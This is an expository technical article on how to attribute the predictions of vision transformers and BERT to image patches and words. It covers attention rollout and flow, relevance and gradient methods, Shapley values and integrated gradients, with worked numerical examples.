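# Explaining the predictions of vision transformers and BERT-style language models

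## What does it mean to attribute a prediction of ViT or BERT?

A transformer is a neural network that turns its input into a sequence of vectors and mixes them in each layer through self-attention. Self-attention is a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the input. Engineers first built transformers for machine translation. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained one as a general text encoder, which a user can fine-tune, for example, to sort reviews into positive and negative. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied nearly the same network to images and named it the Vision Transformer, or ViT.

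Both models output a score for each class without an explanation. Feature attribution methods are meant to explain the prediction by assigning each image patch or word a number that represents its contribution.

These encoders are still widely used, mostly inside larger systems. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists document retrieval for chatbots, quality filtering of training data and reward modelling among the uses of BERT-style models. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent vision-language models such as Qwen3-VL encode images with essentially the original ViT. In some of these uses, the encoder outputs a vector instead of a class. Others are classification tasks, as in *GLiNER Guard* (2026), which proposes compact encoders as an always-on first filter for unsafe text.

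### From pixels and words to a class score

A ViT that uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels divides a 224 × 224 image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The model multiplies this list by a learned matrix to get the patch's embedding, a vector that also has 768 entries in the standard "Base" size.

BERT uses a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. Common words are single pieces, and rarer words are split into several. For example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash marks show that the piece continues a word. The two-word review "not good" becomes two pieces, and BERT looks up a learned vector for each in a table.

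The patches and word pieces are the models' tokens, the units the transformer processes. Both models also put a classification token, or [CLS], at the start of the sequence, which doesn't represent any part of the input. BERT adds a separator at the end as well. In total, 197 vectors now represent the image, and four represent the review.

Self-attention alone does not account for order, so both models add a learned position embedding to each vector. BERT also adds a vector that marks whether a token belongs to the first or second text of a pair. ViT numbers its patches in a single line, and the numbering does not indicate rows or columns. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViT learns this layout during training, giving neighbouring patches similar position embeddings.

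Then come the layers, twelve of them in the Base size of either model. Each has two parts. The first is self-attention, in which three learned matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, these give

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The product $QK^{\top}$ compares every query with every key. The softmax turns each row of the result into positive weights that sum to 1, and the token's output is the average of all the value vectors under those weights. Each layer does this twelve times in parallel, in "heads" with their own matrices and $d = 64$, and a further learned matrix combines the results. One pass of the image through ViT-Base therefore produces 144 attention matrices of 197 by 197. For "not good" they are 4 by 4.

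The second part, a feed-forward network, processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector from 768 to 3,072 entries, applies the GELU function to each entry and shrinks the vector back to 768. GELU multiplies a number $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, so 1 becomes about 0.84 and −1 becomes about −0.16. Large positive values stay almost unchanged, while large negative values become nearly zero.

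Around both parts runs a skip connection, which adds the part's input to its output. Layer normalisation also acts at each part. It subtracts the mean of a token's 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The order differs between the two models. ViT normalises before each part, so that a layer computes

$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\mathrm{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')),$$

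with MLP for the feed-forward network. BERT keeps the order of the original transformer, which Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, set out in one notation for both models: the sum comes first and the normalisation after it, as in $\mathrm{LN}(z + \mathrm{Attention}(z))$. In ViT a patch's embedding thus has an unbroken path of additions up to the last layer, while BERT rescales everything twice per layer.

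The classifier uses only the [CLS] vector from the last layer. A learned matrix with one row per class turns this vector into one score per class, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A patch or word can therefore affect the prediction only through the information that attention carries from it to [CLS] before classification.

If all these steps were linear, the score would be a sum with one term per token, and each term would be that token's attribution. But what one token adds depends on the rest of the input, because the attention weights depend on the tokens they weight, layer normalisation makes each entry of a vector depend on all the others, and the same change to GELU's input has different effects at different starting values.

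Dosovitskiy and colleagues took ViT's Base and Large configurations directly from BERT, so the models share even their dimensions. BERT-Base has 110 million parameters and ViT-Base has 86 million. Nearly all of the difference comes from BERT's table of word pieces (30,000 × 768, about 23 million numbers).

Any method that changes an input slightly, or moves gradually from an empty input to the real one, is better justified for pixels than for words, because pixel values vary continuously and words don't. An image halfway to black is still an image, only dimmer. The average of the vectors for "good" and "bad" is a point in BERT's 768-dimensional space, but it corresponds to no entry in the vocabulary, and BERT never received it as an input in training.

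ViT and BERT also differ in input length. At 224 pixels, ViT always receives 196 patches. At 384 pixels it receives 576, and the position embeddings have to be stretched to fit. BERT takes any input up to 512 tokens. Removing a tenth of the input therefore means removing about 20 patches from an image but only one word from a ten-word sentence. BERT also has a [MASK] token that can fill the place of a removed word. In pre-training, Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens for prediction and replaced most of those with [MASK]. A ViT trained on labelled images has no equivalent, which matters for any method that has to withhold a token.

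### Attribution and its target

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines an attribution as a vector $\phi(f, x)$ that distributes credit or blame for the prediction $f(x)$ among the features of the input $x$. For ViT and BERT, the natural features are the tokens, which gives 196 scores for the image and two for the review. [CLS] and the separator usually get no score because they carry no content of their own.

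The definition requires a single number to explain, but a classifier outputs a score for each class, so we choose a target class $c$ and explain its score $f_c$. The target class need not be the predicted one. If the model labels an image of a dog beside a cat as "dog", we can still ask which patches raise the "cat" score.

An attribution method is class-specific if its scores change with the target class. Attention weights don't depend on the target class, so a method that uses only attention weights gives "dog" and "cat" the same map. Mondal and Jagtap (2026) criticize attention rollout for this in *In Transformer We Trust?*. Rollout adds the identity matrix to each layer's attention matrix to account for the skip connection, then multiplies the results across all layers.

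Attribution scores also depend on whether $f_c$ is the logit or the probability. Suppose the logits are 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", with no other classes, so that the probability of "cat" is 0.73. A patch that lowers the "dog" logit to 0 and leaves the "cat" logit unchanged raises that probability to 0.88. The patch should therefore get a positive score when we explain the probability of "cat", but a score of zero when we explain its logit. Sarpong and Commey take the logit as standard, while Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, explain the probability. Both choices are valid, but their scores are not interchangeable.

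Even with the target fixed, the definition allows many different attributions. Credit is always relative to a reference, such as a black image or an average input, and Sarpong and Commey argue that no method is free of such assumptions. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading attributions as causal effects. Most methods compute an association relative to the chosen reference, which is causal only under assumptions about how the data arose.

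*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two standards for judging these candidate answers. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, which for a map of scores mostly means that the high scores fall where a person would point. If a ViT has learned to recognise boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water, which looks wrong to people, while a map that outlines the hull is plausible but unfaithful.

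An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the model more when it was right, even though the highlighted words would have nothing to do with the prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for a judge who consults a model's forecast of reoffending.

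Most attribution methods are claimed to be faithful, but nobody can observe faithfulness directly. Researchers rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so there will always be a counterexample. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

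### The Shapley value

One way to decide how credit should be divided is to write down the rules that a fair division must obey and see what satisfies them. Lloyd Shapley did this in 1953 for games in which players earn a joint profit. To carry the idea over, treat the $n$ tokens as players. A coalition $S$ is a subset of the tokens that stays visible while the rest are withheld, and $v(S)$ is the model's score for the target class given that subset. With $N$ for the full set of tokens, the Shapley value of token $i$ is

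$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in the score when token $i$ joins the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the tokens in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So if the tokens are revealed one at a time, the formula gives the change in the score when $i$ appears, averaged over every possible order.

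Four axioms single this formula out, and no other rule satisfies all of them. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives them in the form that suits a classifier:

- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the score with all tokens minus the score with none.
- Symmetry: two tokens that make the same difference to every coalition get the same value.
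- Linearity: if $v$ is a weighted sum of two games, the values are the same weighted sum of the values in each. An attribution for the average of two models is the average of their attributions.
- Null player: a token that never changes the score gets zero.

Textbook versions often set $v(\varnothing) = 0$, since a company with no members earns nothing. A classifier still outputs some probability when it has no input, and that probability has to be subtracted from the total.

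For the input "not good", a model might give the target class "positive" a probability of 0.5 with no words, 0.4 with only "not", 0.9 with only "good" and 0.1 with both. The two words can appear in two orders.

| Order | Change when "not" appears | Change when "good" appears |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| "good", then "not" | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
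| Average | −0.45 | +0.05 |

The values sum to −0.40, which is 0.1 − 0.5, as efficiency requires. Shapley values are specific to the target class. If the target class is "negative" instead, every probability $p$ becomes $1 - p$ and the signs flip, to +0.45 and −0.05.

A simpler rule would be to remove each word from the full review and record the change. This gives −0.8 for "not" and −0.3 for "good". These total −1.1, but the probability fell by only 0.4. Adding each word to an empty review instead gives −0.1 for "not" and +0.4 for "good", and their total, +0.3, has the wrong sign.

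The +0.05 for "good" may still look strange, since the word on its own raises the probability to 0.9. It is small because the two words interact. If their separate effects of −0.1 and +0.4 simply added, the full review would score 0.8, but it scores 0.1. The Shapley value assigns half of this −0.7 difference to each word, giving −0.1 − 0.35 = −0.45 for "not" and 0.4 − 0.35 = +0.05 for "good". This split is fair by the axioms, but a reader cannot tell from the two values alone that the words interacted. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who use heat maps as explanations tend to assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is false even for an input as short as "not good".

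The formula has two practical problems. First, the model has to produce sensible scores for partial inputs, and the 0.5 for "no words" depends on how one withholds a word. Second, the number of coalitions doubles with each token, so "not good" has four and an image of 196 patches has about $10^{59}$.

### Five tests

Researchers compare attribution methods mainly by a handful of tests, most of which also withhold tokens:

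- Deletion removes tokens from the highest score down and tracks the probability of the target class; a fast fall, and so a small area under the curve, counts as good.
- Insertion starts from an empty input and adds tokens in the same order; a fast rise and a large area count as good.
- Comprehensiveness, mostly for text, is the drop in probability after removal of the top-scoring tokens; higher is better.
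- Sufficiency is the drop when only the top-scoring tokens remain; lower is better.
- The pointing game, for images, is the share of cases in which the highest score falls on the object that a human annotator marked.

For the input "not good" and the target class "negative", the top-ranked token is "not". Removing it lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.1, so the comprehensiveness is 0.8. Keeping only "not" gives a probability of 0.6, so the sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

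Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are proxies for faithfulness, and researchers dispute how far to trust them. The pointing game relies on human annotation, so it measures plausibility by the standard of Jacovi and Goldberg, who say that a test of faithfulness should not use human labels. For example, a faithful map for the ViT that recognises boats by the water would lose points because it highlights the water instead of the boat.

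## Do attention weights show what the model relied on?

A patch or word can reach the classifier only through attention, and the model already computes attention weights when it makes a prediction. The attribution method that needs the least extra computation is therefore to draw the [CLS] row of an attention matrix, which holds one weight per token, as a heat map. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) argue in *What Does BERT Look At?* that such weights are easy to interpret because each measures how much one word counts when the model computes the next vector for another.

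They also found that some weights follow grammar. For each of the 144 heads in BERT-Base, they took the word with the largest weight as the head's guess at a grammatical link. One head in layer 8 connects direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, though BERT had no training in grammar. Always guessing the word two places back gets 40.0%. However, that head was picked as the best of 144 for direct objects, and the best single head across all relations scores only 34.5%, against 26.3% for always guessing the next word. Even if a head tracks direct objects perfectly, the classifier might not use the result, so this is weak evidence about any particular prediction.

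### The dispute of 2019

Three papers in 2019 tested whether attention weights explain predictions, but they used mostly recurrent networks and none used BERT. A bidirectional LSTM, for example, reads a text word by word in both directions and outputs one vector per word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors for the classifier.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output with respect to the word and the change in the output when the word is removed. On IMDb movie reviews, the average rank correlation with the gradient was 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

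Next, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. For each text, they searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that moved the output by no more than 0.01, and they often found some. In one negative review, the original weights highlight "waste" and the replacement weights highlight "was", yet the prediction is the same. They conclude that a heat map of either set would mislead, since the two words can't both be responsible. There were exceptions, such as hospital records showing that a patient had diabetes, where a few words were decisive and changing the weights did change the prediction.

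Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that this search was too easy. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so the search can adjust 179 weights while preserving only one output. It also adjusts the weights freely, although in the real network they are produced by a component trained together with the rest of the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained an entire second LSTM to match the first one's predictions while keeping its attention weights far from the first one's. This was harder, but on IMDb they still got a model with the same accuracy and clearly different weights.

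Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the attention weights to guide a small network that processes each word in isolation. On IMDb, this network reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an adversarial model. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter. They also showed that some of the earlier test cases were uninformative. On a news dataset, an LSTM scored 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned weights, so learning the weights made almost no difference to performance.

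I find both results compatible.

Attention weights can be informative about words in general without being the only faithful explanation of a given prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that whether the weights count as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. In a recurrent network with attention over sentences, deleting the largest weight left the decision unchanged for at least 84% of documents on each of four datasets. They then deleted weights one after another until the decision flipped, ordering them either by size or by their gradients. In every model whose encoder mixes information between words, the gradient order flipped the decision with fewer deletions at least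 1.6 times as often as the size order did.

In models without such an encoder, ranking attention weights by size did about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for the simpler network. Attention weights are a better guide to what the model relied on when each vector still represents its own word than when it already contains information from the rest of the text. BERT and ViT mix their tokens in every layer, so their attention weights may be a poor guide too, although Serrano and Smith did not test multi-head attention or self-attention.

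### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, try to undo this mixing by tracing attention back to the input. Let $V_l$ hold the token vectors after layer $l$, one per row, and let $W_{l+1}$ be the next layer's attention matrix, averaged over heads. If the layer did nothing except average the vectors and add the result through the skip connection, it would compute

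$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W_{l+1}V_l = (I + W_{l+1})V_l.$$

Each row of $I + W_{l+1}$ sums to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve the matrix and use $A_{l+1} = 0.5\,W_{l+1} + 0.5\,I$. Attention rollout is the product $A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$ over all $L$ layers. The [CLS] row of this product gives the scores.

Take a model with two layers and the tokens [CLS], "not" and "good", leaving out the separator. Suppose the attention matrices are

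$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Halving them and adding half the identity gives

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

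and the rollout is

$$A_2A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.40 & 0.34 & 0.26 \\ 0.15 & 0.62 & 0.23 \\ 0.15 & 0.34 & 0.51 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the top row, "not" scores 0.34 and "good" scores 0.26, whereas in the last layer's raw attention "not" has 0.2 and "good" has 0.6. The 0.34 is the sum of three paths from "not" to [CLS]. [CLS] can attend to "not" in the first layer and keep that information in the second (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18). It can also attend in the second layer to the vector for "not" (0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07) or to the vector for "good" (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), which by then contains part of "not".

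Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and a token's score is the largest total flow between it and the final [CLS]. In the example, "not" gets 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.7 and "good" gets 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5. With more layers, paths share pipes, so one needs a maximum-flow algorithm, whose cost grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. (A claim that these flows are Shapley values comes up later, with the Shapley methods for BERT.)

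Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods mainly on a small six-layer encoder that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They compared the final layer's scores with gradients and with "blank-out", the effect of replacing each word with an unknown-word token. They also tested them on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for sentiment classification. The table gives the average rank correlations.

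| Method | Small encoder, blank-out | Small encoder, gradients | DistilBERT, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The large improvement comes from the small encoder. On DistilBERT, the only pre-trained model in the table, all three methods have almost no relation to the gradients.

### What rollout leaves out

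Rollout uses only attention weights, so for a given input it gives the same result for every class. In a sentiment classifier, swapping the two rows of the matrix that turns [CLS] into class scores would exchange "positive" and "negative" in every output but leave the rollout unchanged.

Rollout also doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the target score. It multiplies matrices whose entries are all zero or above, so the entries of the product are too. Both kinds of word get positive numbers, and evidence that should cancel adds up instead.

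The derivation also left out the value vectors. Attention adds each token's value vector multiplied by its weight, so a token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, less than half the length of 0.2 added by a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, reports that taking the lengths into account reduces BERT's apparent attention to special tokens.

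Finally, rollout ignores the feed-forward networks, which hold about two-thirds of each layer's parameters. It also assumes that the skip connection always supplies half of the result, but its true share is smaller when the attention part contributes a much longer vector than the skip connection does.

### Tokens that lose their place

A heat map assigns each score to a patch or word, which makes sense only if the vector at that position still carries information about that patch or word. In both kinds of model, this is not true of some tokens.

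In BERT, the main example of tokens that receive a lot of attention but have little effect on the output is the separators. Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, most of them 128 tokens long with two separators each. Equal attention would give each separator less than 1% of the weight, but in layers 6 to 10 the separators together received more than half. From layer 5 on, changing the attention to them had little effect on BERT's output. The separators' own attention went almost entirely to themselves and each other, so they collected little from the words and are unlikely to have stored information about the whole passage. Clark and colleagues therefore suggest that a head attends to the separator when the head's function doesn't apply. In the head that links direct objects to verbs, for instance, most words that aren't nouns attend to the separator.

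Fine-tuning doesn't remove the problem. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) found that in the output layer, [CLS] attends most to the separator on most tasks and to punctuation on the rest. A heat map of that layer must either show a large score on a token without content or hide that token and scale up the remaining scores.

ViT has no separator token, but some large models use background patches for a similar purpose. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the patch tokens in DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels, have vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These tokens lie mostly in uniform areas such as plain backgrounds, where a patch looks like its neighbours and overwriting it loses little information. Similar outliers appear in models trained with labels or captions.

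Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens to find out what the outliers contain. These models recovered a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from an outlier. Outliers were better for predicting the class of the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, one outlier gave 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for one ordinary token and 87.3% for [CLS]. So if [CLS] gives a large weight to a patch of sky, it may be using information about the aircraft that the model has stored in that patch's token, and a heat map of the weights would highlight the sky instead of the aircraft.

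One remedy is to add a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and that the model can use as storage. Training with registers removed the outliers and made the attention maps smoother. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons and moves their output to an extra token at test time, without retraining. However, registers may not be a simple replacement for the outliers, since *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) links registers more to high-level concepts and outliers more to structure and texture.

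Even without outliers, a patch's vector may not indicate which object the patch shows. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) examined patch decoding, which applies the classifier to each patch token as if it were [CLS]. It tested a common expectation among researchers, that the patches on an object score higher on average for its class, such as "elephant", than the background patches do. This was true in 98.4% of images for a standard ViT-B/16, but in only 6.4% for a ViT-B/16 trained with a different optimisation method, sharpness-aware minimisation, and 2.0% for the image encoder of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions.

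The inverted classifiers still classify accurately, and Schaffer and colleagues rule out long vectors and registers as the cause of the inversion. They also prove that a toy transformer can implement the same optimal classification rule with weights that give either kind of map. Training constrains what the classifier does with [CLS], but in most ViT classifiers nothing requires the same readout to work on patches. An inverted map therefore doesn't show that the model relied on the background, since one can't tell a patch's role from its vector without checking how the rest of the network uses it.

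### Adding relevance and gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, keep rollout's product over layers but replace the attention weights with numbers that depend on the target class. Their method has five steps:

1. Give the target class a relevance of 1 and every other class 0.
2. Pass this relevance back through the network by fixed rules that divide it among each layer's inputs, and record how much arrives at each attention weight. (A later section explains the rules.)
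3. Compute the gradient of the target score with respect to each attention weight.
4. Multiply relevance by gradient for each weight, set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix for the skip connection.
5. Multiply the resulting matrices across layers and read off the [CLS] row, without the special tokens. For ViT, arrange the scores in the patch grid and enlarge it to the size of the image.

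For layer $b$ with $H$ heads, the fourth step is

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\bigl(\nabla A_h^{(b)} \odot R_h^{(b)}\bigr)^{+},$$

where $\nabla A$ is the gradient, $R$ the relevance, $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry, and $+$ the replacement of negative numbers by zero. Suppose that two heads both let [CLS] read from "good". In the first, the relevance is 0.3 and the gradient 0.5, which gives 0.15. In the second, the relevance is 0.4 and the gradient −0.2, which gives −0.08 and so counts as zero. The average is 0.075. With a different target class, both the relevance and the gradients change, and so does the map.

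The backward pass also runs through the value vectors and feed-forward networks that rollout ignores. But the method uses the sign only to discard evidence against the target class, so the final map can't show that "not" lowers the score for "positive". Like rollout, it also assumes that contributions combine across layers by matrix multiplication.

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on ViT-Base in two ways. They masked 10% to 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images and measured the area under the accuracy curve, which resembles the deletion test but uses accuracy instead of probability. They also compared the maps with human outlines of the objects in 4,276 images. Their baselines included Grad-CAM, a method from convolutional networks that weights a layer's features by their gradients, and a partial form of relevance propagation that stops at the last attention layer. All figures are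 percentages.

| Method | Highest scores masked first (lower is better) | Lowest scores masked first (higher is better) | Pixel accuracy against outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70 |
| Partial relevance propagation | 19.64 | 50.49 | 76.31 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54 |
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 64.44 |

The method came first on every measure. Its lead over rollout was largest on the outline test, which measures plausibility, and only about one point when the lowest-scoring parts of the input were masked first. When Chefer and colleagues used only the last layer, the area for masking the highest scores first rose from 17.03 to 18.01 (lower is better), which still beat every baseline. So most of the gain came from combining relevance with gradients rather than from the product over layers.

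For text, Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Base on movie reviews in which people had marked the passages that justify the label. They compared the 10 to 80 highest-scoring tokens in each of 200 test reviews with the marked tokens, and their method had a higher F1 score than the baselines throughout this range. This is again a test of plausibility. They ran no masking test on BERT, so their evidence for faithfulness comes only from images. The results also date from 2020, compare against methods of that time, and leave out Shapley methods because of the computation they require.

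### TransMM and its extension

The same three researchers later proposed a simpler variant, TransMM, which drops the relevance pass and multiplies each attention weight by its own gradient:

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\bigl(\nabla A_h^{(b)} \odot A_h^{(b)}\bigr)^{+}.$$

The rest stays the same. The gradient makes up for much of what raw attention lacks. A head's output for token $i$ is $O_i = \sum_j A_{ij}V_j$, so the gradient of the target score $y$ with respect to one weight is

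$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial O_i}\cdot V_j.$$

This gradient is large only if token $j$'s value vector points in a direction to which the target score is sensitive. A separator token with a large weight but little effect on the output therefore gets a small score. However, the gradient describes only small changes to the weights, and TransMM does not account for patches whose vectors contain information from elsewhere in the image.

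*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) extends TransMM with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a token's vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. For each patch, Šula multiplies the strength of each feature by the gradient of the target score along that feature. The combined result strengthens or weakens the patch's attention before TransMM multiplies the layers.

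Šula tested this extension on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and natural images, using a fine-tuned ViT-B/16 and a CLIP encoder. Compared with TransMM, it improved scores on a pixel-removal test by 1.8% to 10.8% and on two other measures of faithfulness by 9.7% to 43.0%. The improvement was statistically significant on all three measures for one dataset and on two of the three for the others. Neither the feature strengths nor the gradients helped enough on their own. However, the method requires training sparse autoencoders for each model before explaining any of its predictions, and the thesis has no results for text.

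## How are gradients used, and where do they mislead?

TransMM uses the gradient of the target score with respect to the attention weights. An older family of methods takes the gradient with respect to the input, which requires no attention matrices and works for almost any neural network. This gradient measures how fast the score changes when one input number changes slightly, and one backward pass computes it for every input number.

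### From the gradient to integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the plain gradient of the score, $\partial f_c/\partial x_i$, often taken as an absolute value. Gradient times input multiplies this gradient by the input value, giving $x_i\,\partial f_c/\partial x_i$. For the linear function $3x_1 - 2x_2$ at the input $(1, 2)$, the gradients are 3 and −2, and the products are 3 and −4. The products add up to the output, −1, so each product is its input's share of the output. In a transformer, the products generally don't add up to the score, for reasons given in the next section.

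Gradients of deep networks also tend to fluctuate between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad averages them over $n$ copies of the input with random noise $\epsilon_k$ added:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f_c(x+\epsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}.$$

*GrAInS* (2025), which compares such methods on generative models, names saturation as another weakness of the plain gradient besides instability. For example, $F(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ grows from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, even though $x$ is the only input. SmoothGrad barely helps. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, only 2.3% of the noisy copies of $x$ fall below 1, so the average gradient is 0.023.

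Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to motivate integrated gradients. They choose a baseline $x'$ that stands for "no information", move in a straight line from it to the real input, and average the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

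Along the path from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the gradient of $\min(x,1)$ is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole output. In practice, the integral is approximated by averaging over steps, usually between 20 and 300 according to Sundararajan and colleagues, and each step requires computing one gradient.

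Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. This is the efficiency axiom of the Shapley value, with the baseline in place of the empty coalition. But completeness fixes only the total, not each input's share. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

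### One number per word

A word can't be changed slightly, so for BERT one takes the gradient with respect to the word's embedding. This gives 768 numbers per word, and there are two common ways to reduce them to the one a heat map needs. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) takes the norm, or length, of each word's vector of integrated gradients. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) takes the dot product of the averaged gradient and the difference between the embedding and the baseline, which adds up the 768 signed scores.

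The choice can reverse an explanation. Suppose that embeddings had only two entries, with these values:

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Norm of gradient | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | (1, 2) | (2, −2) | 2.83 | −2 |
| "good" | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | +3 |

The norm gives "not" twice the score of "good", while the dot product ranks "good" first and counts "not" as evidence against the target class. A norm is never negative, so it can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, and it doesn't preserve completeness. The dot product preserves completeness, but large positive and negative entries can cancel and leave an influential word with a score near zero.

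### Which baseline means "no words"?

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for images and an embedding of zeros for text. They advise checking that the model's output at the baseline is near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the prediction itself. That advice suits a classifier with a thousand classes, but in a two-class sentiment model, a probability of zero for "positive" means the model is certain of "negative", and the neutral value is 0.5.

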